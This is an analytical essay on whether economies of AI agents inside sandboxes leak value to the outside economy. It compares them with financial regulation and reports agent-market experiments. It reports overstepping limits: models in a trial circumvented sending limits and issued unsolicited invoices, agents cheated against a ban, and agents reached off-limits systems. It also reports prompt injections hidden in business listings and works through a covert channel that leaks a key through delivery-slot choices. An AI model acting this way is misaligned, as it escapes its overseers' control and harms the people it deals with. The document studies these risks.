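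There is little sign that growth itself widened the wedge. Inflation widened it under Regulation Q and in Cuba, and investors' expectations widened it for the renminbi. Governments set the wedge themselves for import duties. Growth may even have narrowed the wedge around Shenzhen, because other Chinese cities wanted the same success and the government gave them similar terms.

Control of the ledger and the lack of an outside exit seem to explain the results better than size does. An airline records every mile and decides what miles can buy. Under Stock Connect, the exchanges and clearing houses send the proceeds of each sale back where the money came from. But the banks behind conduits also kept good records, and they used the conduits to avoid capital rules, so the record-keeper's incentives matter too. An airline loses money when brokers sell its seats, whereas a Swiss bank earned fees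 from clients who hid their wealth. This pattern is suggestive, but we can't tell the explanations apart with only ten cases that differ in so many ways.

### Which boundaries people study

These ten cases are not a random sample, because historians and economists write more about famous leaks than about boundaries that hold for thirty years. Suppose 20 out of 100 regimes leak badly, and researchers study 15 of those but only four of the 80 that hold. Someone who read all the research would find that 15 of the 19 regimes studied leaked badly, or 79%, although the true figure is 20%.

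This kind of selection could also create a false link between size and leakage. A leak from a town's currency may interest a local newspaper, while one from the dollar banking system interests central banks for decades. The famous cases would then be mostly large regimes that leaked, even if small regimes leaked just as often. Cases chosen because the boundary held, such as airline miles, can bias the comparison in the other direction.

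A better approach is to collect every rule of a given kind before looking at what happened. In *Regulatory arbitrage in action*, Reinhardt and Sowerbutts (2015) compared more than 1,000 actions by regulators in 68 countries with data on lending by foreign banks. After a country tightened capital rules, quarterly growth in borrowing from foreign banks by its companies and households rose by 1.3 percentage points for about half a year. They found no increase after a country tightened lending standards, such as limits on the size of a mortgage relative to the house's value.

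Reinhardt and Sowerbutts attribute the difference to which lenders each rule covers. Lending standards usually apply to every loan in the country, but capital rules don't cover the branches of foreign banks. The leak also disappeared in countries where foreign banks operated mainly through subsidiaries, which the host country supervises. These findings support the view that having a way to operate outside the rules matters, and they draw on far more evidence than a comparison of ten famous cases.

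The International Monetary Fund study *Effects of Macroprudential Policy* (Araujo, Patnam and colleagues, 2020) combined 6,627 results from 58 studies of rules meant to keep the financial system stable. Only 59 of those results measured leakage to nonbanks or foreign lenders. On average, every group of rules leaked, but housing rules leaked very little. Rules such as reserve requirements directly reduced lending by about 0.13 standard deviations, and leakage offset about 0.08 of that. Subtracting the leakage from the direct effect suggests that more than a third of the effect survived, though Araujo and colleagues call this calculation crude.

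Large samples also have a selection problem, because journals may prefer striking results. *Borrower-Based Macroprudential Measures and Credit Growth* (Malovaná, Hodula and colleagues, 2022) found that studies of limits on borrowers reported an average fall of 1.6 percentage points in annual credit growth. Correcting for publication bias cut that estimate by about half. Published studies may therefore exaggerate how well financial rules work, even if historians exaggerate how often boundaries fail.

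These samples also cover only financial rules, mostly from recent decades, so they don't show how often customs zones or special currencies fail. A fair test of the argument from size would start with a complete list, such as the roughly 3,000 economic zones that the World Bank counted in 2008. Researchers would then follow every zone, including those where nothing notable happened, and record how much value it held and what share leaked.

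## What presses on the boundary of an AI agent economy

Nobody can yet run such a test on economies of AI agents, because nobody has observed a large sealed one. The reasons to expect pressure on the boundary of such an economy come from theory, small experiments in which agents trade or run a shop, and the payment systems that companies are building for agents.

### Designed or emergent, permeable or impermeable

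*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, classifies agent economies by origin and permeability. Someone may design an agent economy, for example to test agents safely, or it may emerge as many people start using agents for their own reasons. Permeability is how much events in the agent economy can affect the human economy, and vice versa. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

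| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | A company's agent market that lets members cash out their credits | A laboratory simulation with pretend money |
| Emergent | Shopping agents that pay ordinary merchants by card | Agents that trade only with one another because shops refuse to deal with them |

An agent economy that is both emergent and fully permeable amounts to agents taking part in the existing economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect something close to this unless people decide otherwise.

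Permeability is a broader idea than leakage, because a boundary that stops money from leaving may do little to stop a crisis from spreading. Suppose a supermarket orders its milk through an agent market, and the market freezes for a day. The shelves are empty the next morning, even though no money crossed the boundary without permission. Tomašev and colleagues worry about this kind of contagion and cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden fall in share prices.

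They add that permeability depends partly on the share of all economic activity that goes through the sandbox. This resembles the argument from size, but it concerns damage spreading outside the sandbox rather than participants escaping its rules. If the agent market freezes, a supermarket that orders 1% of its milk there can cope and one that orders all of it there can't, though neither has more reason than before to break the rules.

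### Useless if sealed

According to Tomašev and colleagues, "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless", because agents have to deal with people and businesses that use ordinary money. For example, negotiating a good price for a hotel room achieves nothing if the hotel never receives the booking.

This claim is too strong if taken literally, because a simulation can teach researchers a good deal even if no money or goods ever leave it. But the researchers take the results out, so something of value still crosses the boundary. The practical question is which things may cross and who checks them.

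Second, they claim that permeability results from many people's choices, so no single person or company controls it. Suppose ten companies agree that their agents will trade only in shared credits, but one then lets its agents accept dollars as well. Sellers who prefer dollars move to that company, which gives the other nine a reason to copy it. The tax havens of 2009 were in a similar position, since each could gain customers from neighbours that signed more treaties.

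This applies best to an economy that emerges without a plan. If one company runs the whole market, it can set most of the rules itself, as an airline does with its miles, but it still doesn't control its members' bank accounts.

The third claim is that a separate currency for agents could partly insulate the human economy. Suppose a company keeps $1 million in the bank and $10,000 in agent-market credits, and a trading error halves the value of the credits. The company loses $5,000. If its agents had been trading directly from the bank account, the error could have cost it far more.

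The agent economy becomes less insulated from the ordinary economy as companies hold more credits. The insulation also depends on what the issuer has promised. If the issuer redeems every credit for a dollar, worried holders will all ask for their dollars at once, and a problem among agents becomes a run on a company with ordinary debts. Tomašev and colleagues accept that people would need some way to exchange credits for ordinary money, and they suggest human oversight of the exchange. They also discuss community currencies that people can exchange only in small amounts or not at all.

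### What principals want

Principals pay for computing in ordinary money. In a trial by the research group Bottleneck Labs, seven AI models each received $300 and 72 hours to earn money on their own. None made any regular income, and their computing services cost $2,833, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026). That is about $405 per model, more than each started with. A company may accept such losses in a trial, but it will eventually want returns it can use to pay the bill, and credits will only help if the computing provider accepts them.

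The most direct route is to cash out the credits. If the issuer won't redeem them, a principal can try to sell the whole account, or spend the credits on something for another person who pays in dollars, as mileage brokers do with flights.

A principal can also take information or finished work out of the market. Suppose a company's agents pay other agents in credits to compile a survey of suppliers, and the company sells the survey to a client for $20,000. No credits have left the market, but the company has in effect turned them into dollars. Whether this counts as leakage is unclear, because the operator probably set up the market to produce useful work. The operator could let members use results themselves but forbid resale, but the file is the same in both cases, so the operator couldn't tell from it which one a member intends.

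Borrowing lets a principal spend the value of a balance without selling it. Suppose a company offers credits worth $1 million as security for a bank loan of $500,000. If the credits then lose 60% of their value and the company fails, the bank can recover at most $400,000 and loses at least $100,000, even though nobody cashed out any credits. A bank would make this loan only if it could take over the credits and use or sell them, so a ban on transfers would make this kind of borrowing much harder.

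Finally, principals can lobby the operator or the government for a gateway. Growth matters more here than on the other routes, because a company with $50 million in credits can hire a full-time lobbyist to argue for convertibility, while a member with $50 is unlikely to write to anyone about it. Many small holders can have a similar effect, as the Utah legislature found when it tried to restrict money market funds.

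### A payment the ledger doesn't show

Principals can also pay one another in ordinary money for favours inside the market. They would have a strong reason to do so under one design that Tomašev and colleagues discuss, which builds on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of a fair auction. Everyone would start with the same amount of currency, and agents would bid for shared resources such as computing time. Ideally, nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own. Because a rich principal starts with no more of this currency than a poor one, any advantage from wealth has to come from outside the auction.

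Suppose a shared data centre gives each member 100 credits a month and auctions priority computing time. Members can't buy, sell or cash out credits. A drug company and a games studio both want the same overnight slot, which is worth $5,000 to the drug company and $1,000 to the studio. If both bid all their credits, the operator picks the winner at random.

The drug company instead sends the studio $2,000 by bank transfer, and the studio keeps its agent out of the auction. The table shows what each can expect from the two arrangements, excluding the credits they save.

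| | Drug company | Games studio | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing lots | $2,500 | $500 | $3,000 |
| Side payment | $3,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 |
| Gain from the side payment | $500 | $1,500 | $2,000 |

The ledger shows one bidder, who won the slot for a single credit. Every entry is accurate, but an auditor might wrongly conclude that demand was low that night. The side payment has some benefit, since the slot goes to the company that values it more. But it defeats the purpose of equal credits, because a charity with the same deadline and no spare cash could not have made the offer.

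As in the break-even model, the favour has to be large enough to cover the cost of arranging it. The two companies' joint gain is half the difference between their valuations, here $2,000. If finding a partner and agreeing on terms costs $500, their valuations must differ by at least $1,000. Adding thousands of small slots would therefore create little of this pressure unless members made standing agreements that covered many slots.

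### Agents' own reasons to reach outside

An agent can also press on the boundary without instructions from its principal or any desire for money, because outside resources often help with its task. If its training or instructions reward correct answers, more computing time or a copy of somebody else's answers may raise its score. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in 2025 that more autonomous AIs "may have reason to acquire resources without human oversight". It presented this as a longer-term possibility rather than something it had observed.

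The Bottleneck Labs trial is a small example. A model called Qwen 3.8 advertised a software-checking service by email until it reached a sending limit. It then bought a subscription to another email service and sent 113 more messages. When that service suspended its account, the model used the payment company Stripe to send 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, to people who had not ordered any work. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices. Another model, Grok 4.5, collected 373 email addresses from an online discussion and also began sending invoices after reaching its limits.

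Importers in the Philippines behaved similarly, moving to another route when inspectors closed one. But the models kept looking for an open channel because Bottleneck Labs had told them to earn money, not because they were trying to get rich. A different task would have led them to look for something else. Since the trial covered only seven models for three days, it can show that agents sometimes do this but not how often.

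Competition may encourage agents to break rules. Clark's *Import AI 472* describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to solve mathematics problems and forbade cheating. Nine agents cheated, and another five joined them after some hesitation, partly because the cheaters were getting the credit. The 24 agents that refused to cheat and objected had no way to stop it. An agent market could produce the same pressure if agents that respect the boundary lose business to agents that don't.

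Technical boundaries can fail. In several incidents in 2026, agents being tested reached outside systems their developers had meant to keep off limits. The reported motives were not mainly economic. In one case, Clark reports, agents used an outside website mainly to help one another succeed at their task.

### Agents that run shops

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages. It lost money. Staff talked it into discounts and free items, and it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that sold online for $15, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

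Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and shops in three cities. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager, with less success. The manager turned down more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

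The agent still had to ask a human to pay for its purchases, so a human could check money before it left the shop. Customers looked for other ways to get value out of the shop. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. If the agent sells a bar worth $1,000 for $900, the buyer can resell it and keep $100, while the shop's accounts show an ordinary sale. A human who approves purchases may not notice that the selling price is too low.

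Anthropic then lent the agent to the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal. Journalists there persuaded it to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). They were testing the agent and had little to gain from most of these goods. People with a financial motive would probably try harder, but the owner of a real business would have more reason to stop them.

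Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. It gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and the goal of making a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna hired staff but made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders. At a café Andon Labs also runs with agents, the lead agent advertised for a barista, interviewed applicants by phone and made job offers, according to Fortune (2026). Almost no boundary separates these businesses from the wider economy, because their agents already deal with employees, suppliers and customers in dollars.

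### Markets where agents trade with each other

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) put agents on both sides of each trade, whereas an agent in a shop deals mostly with people. For one week, 69 employees, each with a budget of $100, let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Each agent learned its employee's wishes in an interview of less than ten minutes, then negotiated without further help. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Afterwards, the employees exchanged the goods in person and Anthropic paid out the remaining balances as gift cards.

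Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and only one version counted. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. One broken bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

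Because of these gaps, outside wealth could enter a market even if everyone has the same number of credits. In the version that counted, the average participant made about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases. At that rate, having Opus instead of Haiku would be worth roughly $14, or 14% of the budget. In a real market, principals could buy that advantage by paying for a better model, without making a side payment or breaking any rules. People with weaker agents might not complain, because participants rated the deals as equally fair whichever model made them.

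A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), had agents trade books on behalf of employees in six offices. After a five-minute chat, an agent and the employee it represented ranked two books the same way 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about the people they represented. When it reran the trading with different models and instructions, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

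Neither market put much pressure on its boundary. Participants knew they would get their money and goods at the end, so they had little reason to look for another way to get value out. Anthropic also notes that it did not make *Project Deal* especially competitive or adversarial.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a fully closed market of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. Customers wanted particular dishes or building services at a low price, and the agents searched, negotiated and made simulated payments. When the agents could easily find suitable businesses, the best models came close to the ideal result for customers.

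Bansal and colleagues found that agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Outside money can therefore affect the agent economy in another way, because a principal could gain more by paying for faster computing than by improving its product.

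Some businesses also hid instructions to customers' agents in their own business descriptions. Three of the weaker models often sent all their payments to these businesses, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may do better. Simulated payments have no value, but the same trick would be theft in a market that used ordinary money or credits people could cash out.

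*Magentic Marketplace* used simulated money that nobody could spend, so it can't show how hard principals would try to get money out of the market. *Project Deal* used real money but lasted a week and handled about $4,000. Neither followed a market as it grew, so neither tests whether growth makes an agent economy leak.

### Agents that already use ordinary money

Companies are connecting agents directly to the existing payment system. Bansal and colleagues describe a payment protocol that Google developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. It relies on digitally signed "mandates" for payments that agents start. A mandate might let an agent spend up to $200 on a flight.

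Other systems use digital tokens. *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) describes a network where agents make very small payments to one another and build lasting reputations. At an event in Abu Dhabi in October 2026, agents bought coffee and merchandise and paid one another for services in USDC, a stablecoin tied to the dollar. The agents spent just over $1,000 that day, or about $5 for each of the more than 200 people who took part (Khaleej Times, *AI agents start spending real money, signalling new commerce shift*, 2026). The organiser supplied the tokens and covered the transaction fees.

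Large financial companies are more cautious. The bank BNY and Microsoft had their agents negotiate the price of a US Treasury trade, which The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* describes as the first of its kind. BNY decided in advance what the agents could do and who they could deal with, and people approved the trade before it went through.

These examples are too small and varied to show how much agents spend overall, but they suggest that agent commerce is developing in the permeable form that Tomašev and colleagues expected. An operator introducing a separate agent currency would now have to persuade principals to accept credits with limited uses when their agents can already earn and spend dollars.

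## Where AI agent sandboxes differ from financial perimeters

An operator that persuaded principals to trade in its sandbox economy would have powers that no bank supervisor has. A supervisor writes rules for firms that keep their own accounts and run their own systems, whereas the operator can own the accounts and the software and decide what agents can do. But agents are much easier to copy than banks, and often harder to identify.

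### Powers that a bank supervisor lacks

In the simulated market that Bansal and colleagues built, every agent deals with one central server, which offers five actions: search, send a message, propose an order, pay, and fetch new messages. An agent can't send money to an outside bank, because no such action exists. By contrast, to stop a kind of transfer, a bank supervisor has to ban it, look for it and punish it.

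The operator can also record everything. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ledger that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. Each entry contains a code computed from the previous entry, so an altered entry would no longer match the code in the next one. Investigators could then trace a harmful result back through several agents to the decision that caused it. The operator can't change old entries either, so it has to correct a mistake by adding a new entry that auditors can see.

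If trouble starts, the operator of a sandbox can slow or stop the market. Tomašev and colleagues suggest responses ranging from higher fees for particular agents to a pause on all non-essential activity. A government can close its banks for a day, but then people can't collect wages or pay rent. Stopping an agent can also be difficult, because it may have passed part of its work to other agents that the operator then has to find.

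The operator may even be able to discard a market that went wrong and start again, provided nobody has yet acted on the results. Anthropic had this freedom in Project Deal, where it did not reveal which of the four versions counted until participants had ranked the results of all four.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents are not legal entities, so an agent can't own its balance or sue to recover it, though its principal may be able to. In *R v Lakeman* (2026), the English Court of Appeal held that gold pieces in the online game Old School RuneScape are property that can be stolen. The Supreme Court has refused permission to appeal, according to *From loot to litigation*, by the law firm Wiggin.

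The law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *Pixel plunder* (2026) that the ruling concerns only theft. It doesn't settle what the game's operator may do to a player's balance under its terms. Northwest's terms let it remove Ginsberg from its programme, and an operator with a similar clause could probably cancel a principal's credits. Principals with a lot at stake would have reason to demand better terms before joining.

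### Copying and speed

Copying lets many principals share the fixed cost in the break-even model. Suppose it costs $50,000 to find a way around a market's fees, and the method saves each principal $100 a year. No principal would pay for that alone, but 500 principals would recover the cost in a year. Money market funds also spread their costs across many customers, but they had to find those customers and keep an account for each one. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that people can duplicate an agent's capabilities at almost no extra cost, so the developer of a popular agent could give all its users the method in one update.

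Copying also helps the operator, because thousands of agents using the same method leave the same pattern, and one software change may stop them all. If the operator closes the bypass after ten days, each principal has saved only $2.74, and it takes about 18,250 principals to recover the $50,000. The outcome depends on whether agents find new methods faster than the operator closes old ones. Copying a method is known to be cheap, but nobody knows how fast a bypass would spread.

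Penalties also lose force if a banned agent can return under another name. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, write that starting a new instance of an AI model is "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or creating a corporate one. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can keep earning fees honestly or cheat its customers once and start again. If we leave out deposits and the cost of good service, cheating brings in more money at once when

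*v* × (*θ* − *f*) > *K*

Here *v* is the value customers entrust to the agent, *θ* the share it could take, *f* its fee as a share of that value, and *K* the cost of starting again. Suppose the agent could take 50% and charges 5%. If starting again costs $900, the agent immediately makes more by cheating than by collecting its fee when customers entrust it with over $2,000. If starting again costs $9, the threshold is $20.

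The model describes fraud inside a market rather than escape from it, but it has the same form as the break-even model and gives some support to the argument from size. But a successful agent also loses more future business by cheating. Gatta and colleagues stress that rebuilding a reputation can be hard even when a new identity is easy to get.

Agents can also act too quickly for people to supervise them in real time, as Tomašev and colleagues warn in *Virtual Agent Economies*. If agents make a thousand times as many payments and inspectors check the same number, the expected penalty per payment falls to a thousandth of what it was.

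Unlike a customs service, a sandbox operator can use software to check every payment. The software will catch only what its programmers designed it to detect, so people still have to judge the unclear cases. A highly capable group of agents might overwhelm those people with requests or manipulate them, according to *Distributional AGI Safety*.

### Information that leaves no gap

Mirror statistics work because a tonne of copper that leaves one port should arrive at another. But if a principal copies a supplier's price list out of a sandbox, the original stays where it was and every account still balances. CMS's *From pixels to property* explains that the judges in *Lakeman* found the game's gold "rivalrous" in practice, meaning that one person's use of a piece prevents another's. Many people can use the same price list at once.

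Logging every message doesn't stop an agent from leaking information, because an ordinary transaction can carry a hidden message. Suppose a sandbox lets an agent order deliveries from outside companies but forbids any other contact. For each order, the agent picks one of eight equally convenient time slots. If it has agreed on a code with somebody outside, each choice carries three bits, because 2³ = 8. After 86 orders it has sent 258 bits, enough for a 256-bit encryption key, while the ledger correctly shows 86 deliveries. The operator could stop this by choosing the slots itself, but it would also have to make every other free choice that outsiders can see.

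An agent is largely information. If somebody copies its model weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), the original keeps working inside the sandbox. Resetting the market restores the balances but doesn't remove the copy.

*Distributional AGI Safety* uses the term "leakage problem" for the risk that any channel that makes a market useful could also let dangerous capabilities out. How much this risk matters depends on the sandbox's purpose. If the operator only wants to keep trading losses from reaching principals' bank accounts, a leaked price list does little harm.

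### Moving to another operator

Depositors escaped Regulation Q by moving money to London, but a principal may only have to move its agents to another operator in the same country. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that agents can handle the whole switch, from converting data to testing connections. Platforms will try to block agents, but agents can imitate the way people scroll, click and pause. A principal can also join a second market without leaving the first.

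Operators can discourage members from leaving by not letting them take their credits or reputation with them. *The Agentic Economy* (2025) describes "walled gardens" in which a company provides agents but restricts who they can communicate with. The company could filter out fraud and insure customers against mistakes, but a customer might then need separate agents for work and home that can't coordinate with each other.

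Competition policy could lower these barriers. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) suggests that regulators could stop platforms from blocking users' own agents. The paper also acknowledges that central control makes users easier to govern. A regulator who wants both competition and containment would have to decide which outside agents a platform may refuse.

States could also make it harder for AI agents to escape by changing operators. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has warned that businesses run by algorithms might move to the least regulated jurisdictions. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments can impose conditions on access to computing power and American customers. FATCA worked similarly, because few international banks could do without payments from the United States.

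### Rules in code and rules in law

A sandbox's software can block a forbidden transaction before it happens, whereas a bank can break a rule and pay the fine later. The block works even against a principal whom no court can reach. But it covers only what the programmers foresaw, while an airline's clause against "abuse" can cover tricks that nobody had thought of when the lawyers wrote it.

In the Microsoft market, agents can send one another text messages, which could include offers to settle outside the market. To block such offers, the operator has to work out what each message means, much as regulators under the Volcker rule have to judge why a bank bought a bond.

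The law is also a weaker backup than in banking. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents. The EU's AI Act, for instance, doesn't specify who is responsible when an agent goes beyond its instructions. Courts can still apply ordinary law to the principal, but Arbel and colleagues note that the principal may be abroad, unable to pay or hard to find.

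Linking each agent to a person or company would help, much as banks' duty to identify their customers helps investigators trace money. According to an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), it was too early to tell whether such schemes would work at scale.

### Three kinds of agent market

These differences matter to varying degrees in a research simulation, a company's internal market and an open market.

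| | Research simulation | Internal market | Open market |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a balance is worth outside | Nothing | Whatever the company promises | Often its value in ordinary money |
| Who controls the ledger | The researchers | The company | No single operator |
| Who can join | Agents the researchers create | Agents of staff or departments | Almost anyone |
| Closest historical case | Shenzhen zone | Airline miles | Eurodollar market |

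A research simulation resembles the Shenzhen zone because its makers want to try out rules before using them more widely. *Diagon* (2026), for example, is a test market whose rules researchers can change to compare the results. But a simulated dollar is worth nothing outside the simulation, whereas a duty-free truck was worth more outside the Shenzhen zone. The wedge is therefore zero, and principals gain nothing by taking out their balances, even as the balances grow. Somebody might still want to take out the results or the agents themselves.

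A company that runs an internal market has much the same powers over its credits as an airline has over its miles. It also knows its staff, so a banned agent can't easily return under a new name. But unlike airline customers, colleagues meet every day and can trade favours outside the market. In Project Deal, two agents arranged for one employee to spend a free day with another's dog, and both employees kept the bargain. Both sides presumably valued the deal, but a record of prices would show nothing for it. Departments could also repay one another with unpriced favours.

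Open markets already exist on a small scale. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes websites such as ClawGig that advertise work for agents, are cheap to join and carry out limited checks. A principal needs only one willing operator, just as a Eurodollar depositor needed only one country willing to host a dollar account. But Eurodollar banks were established firms that others could identify. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, or about one for every 88 agents.

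A complete public ledger may prove little in such a market. *AgentValve* (2026) describes a standard for public registries where clients leave feedback on agents, in use on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. Across three blockchains, more than 98% of feedback records contained neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. The median fee for posting a record on Ethereum was 5.5 cents, so 1,000 fake reviews would cost about $55. *Anduin* (2026) warns that payment records can mislead too, because a principal can circulate money among its own accounts to make an agent look popular.

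### Whether finance is the wrong comparison

Unlike money, an agent may look for weaknesses in the barrier around it. The owner of a computer system can also delete an agent, whereas bank depositors have legal rights. For the most part, then, banking history is of little use for understanding sandboxes that run research simulations. For any sandbox, financial history is no basis for predicting whether an agent will break through a technical barrier, as some did in tests in 2026.

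The objection is weaker once principals have something to gain outside. Principals have bank accounts and competitors, and can hire lawyers. The game in *Lakeman* was also a computer system, and its operator controlled the rules and the record of who held what, but the gold still became valuable enough for prosecutors to bring theft charges. Security engineers can test whether an agent can escape, but even if every technical barrier holds, two principals can agree on a price by telephone and pay by bank transfer.

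## Designs that might hold for AI agent economies

A design for an agent economy has to make that telephone call and bank transfer less attractive, since it can't make them impossible. An operator or government can try to change any term of the break-even model, including the wedge and the volume that leaves.

Most of the proposals come from *Virtual Agent Economies*, *Distributional AGI Safety* and research on identifying agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues say that many of their measures are not yet fully developed.

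### Lowering the wedge

An operator could pay members the interest they would earn elsewhere. Suppose members hold $10 million in credits, the operator keeps the matching dollars in a bank, and the bank pays 4%. If the operator passes on the $400,000 a year, nobody needs to cash out to earn interest. When Regulation Q capped interest on American bank deposits, savers returned to banks once market rates fell to the cap. But the operator gives up income, and good returns attract more money, so a failure inside would cost members more. Interest also doesn't help a member that needs dollars to pay its computing bill.

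The operator could also bar activities whose results are worth most outside the economy. It might let agents trade time on a shared data centre but not compile surveys that members can sell to clients. *Distributional AGI Safety* describes a tool that could enforce this. Each agent registers a role, such as data analyst, and the tool gives it only the access that the role requires.

This would exclude some of the market's most useful work, and members could relabel what remained, as Chinese importers did with highly taxed furniture. Charging more credits for work that sells well outside the market may work better, as airlines charge more miles for the seats that brokers want.

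### Identity tied to a responsible person

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that an agent be allowed to join the market only if it has an unforgeable digital identifier that the market has linked to its owner's verified legal identity. The rule also covers agents that other agents create. If the operator banned an agent, its owner could not simply return with a copy. The directory linking agents to owners would put privacy at risk, because anyone who stole it would learn who owns every agent.

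Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed a looser scheme in which each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, would carry an identifier linked to information such as past incidents. They recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. A service could limit how often agents without IDs use it, instead of shutting them out. Chan and colleagues accept that owners could lend their IDs, and they leave open how the scheme would cover agents that people run on their own computers.

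Two newer schemes aim to hide an agent's owner until something goes wrong. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity system in China in which businesses never learn who is behind an agent, but an authority acting under due process can find out. According to the paper, China has already built this system, but that doesn't show that it deters misuse.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace an agent to an account without compulsory registration. Roughly, an investigator places distinctive content where a suspicious agent will read it, and the company that hosts the agent's model searches its logs for that content to find the account. The method works only if a company hosts the model.

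Certificates of good behaviour can mislead if nobody checks the certifier. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites the example of TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy policies, often without examining them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites TRUSTe had certified were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

### Liability and reporting

Knowing who owns an agent raises the expected penalty only if the owner has to pay. American law already puts some of the risk on principals. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, if a consumer gives an agent the credentials for her bank account, the law presumes she authorised its transfers, even those she did not intend. The law does not settle whether she can recover the money from the company that provided the agent.

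A bond works even against a principal whom courts can't reach. *Distributional AGI Safety* suggests that agents post one before taking on high-stakes tasks. An agent would forfeit the bond if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

Suppose a member gains $50 by breaking the rules and the operator catches one offender in ten. The bond has to exceed $500 to deter the member, because 10% of $500 is $50. Honest members have to tie up the same amount. If the operator wrongly takes 1% of their bonds, each loses $5 on average.

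Governments could also require exchanges that turn agent credits into dollars to report who cashed out and the amount, much as banks now report foreigners' accounts.

The nearest existing rules cover card payments. Mondaq reports that Visa has requirements for companies that let users pay through agents. They must register, verify the user's instructions, enforce the user's limits, and keep records. But a report from an exchange would not reveal a payment like the drug company's bank transfer to the games studio, because neither company would have cashed out any credits.

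### A cap and the price of an identity

Suppose an operator caps each member's credits at $500, and a member who breaks the rules by moving credits out gains 10% after other costs. One full account then yields $50. A member with more than $500 can get around the cap by opening accounts under extra identities. The table shows whether that is profitable.

| | Identity costs $5 | Identity costs $80 |
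|---|---|---|
| Profit per account after one crossing | $45 | −$30 |
| Profit per account after two crossings | $95 | $20 |
| Profit on $1 million split among 2,000 accounts, one crossing | $90,000 | −$60,000 |

The cap hardly matters if an identity costs $5. An $80 identity makes the cap effective, but only if each account can be used for just one crossing. A cap on balances doesn't stop a member from emptying an account and refilling it, so the operator also has to limit how much each account can convert over time, or close offending accounts quickly. The operator could instead lower the cap to $40. An account would then yield $4, which is less than even a $5 identity costs, but few companies could do much business with $40.

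Charging everyone $80 would also drive away honest members. A better system makes the first identity cheap and the second very hard to get. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to a unique human. Worldcoin does this by scanning people's irises, while BrightID relies on their connections to people it has already verified.

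People could still rent out their identities. If somebody charges $20, the member who splits a balance keeps $30 of the $50. Companies can create subsidiaries, so they need a separate rule, such as the 24-hour limit planned for businesses that hold digital euros.

Expiry limits balances even without a cap. If credits expire after a month, a company that earns $10,000 of them a month can never hold more than $10,000. Expiry therefore reduces the value at stake, but it also widens the wedge, because a credit that will soon be worthless is a poor substitute for a dollar. Demurrage has the same drawback.

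French households preserved the value of expiring cards, and an agent could do the same with expiring credits by exchanging them within seconds for finished research. *Virtual Agent Economies* mentions fast circulation as a way to prevent hoarding in community currencies, but nobody appears to have tried expiring credits in an agent market.

### Gateways, delays and halts

An operator could put a daily quota on the supervised exchange that *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests, but if members want to convert $300,000 a day and the quota is $100,000, some will sell their credits privately at a discount. A fixed quota also becomes tighter as the market grows, since $100,000 is 10% of a $1 million market but only 1% of a $10 million one. Unless the operator raised the quota, growth alone would widen the wedge, as the argument from size predicts. Chinese regulators have raised several of the quotas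 on their Connect schemes.

The operator could also copy Connect's closed return route by paying dollars only into the account that funded the credits. A member could then keep its trading gains but could not use the market to send dollars to someone else. Finished work and information could still leave the market.

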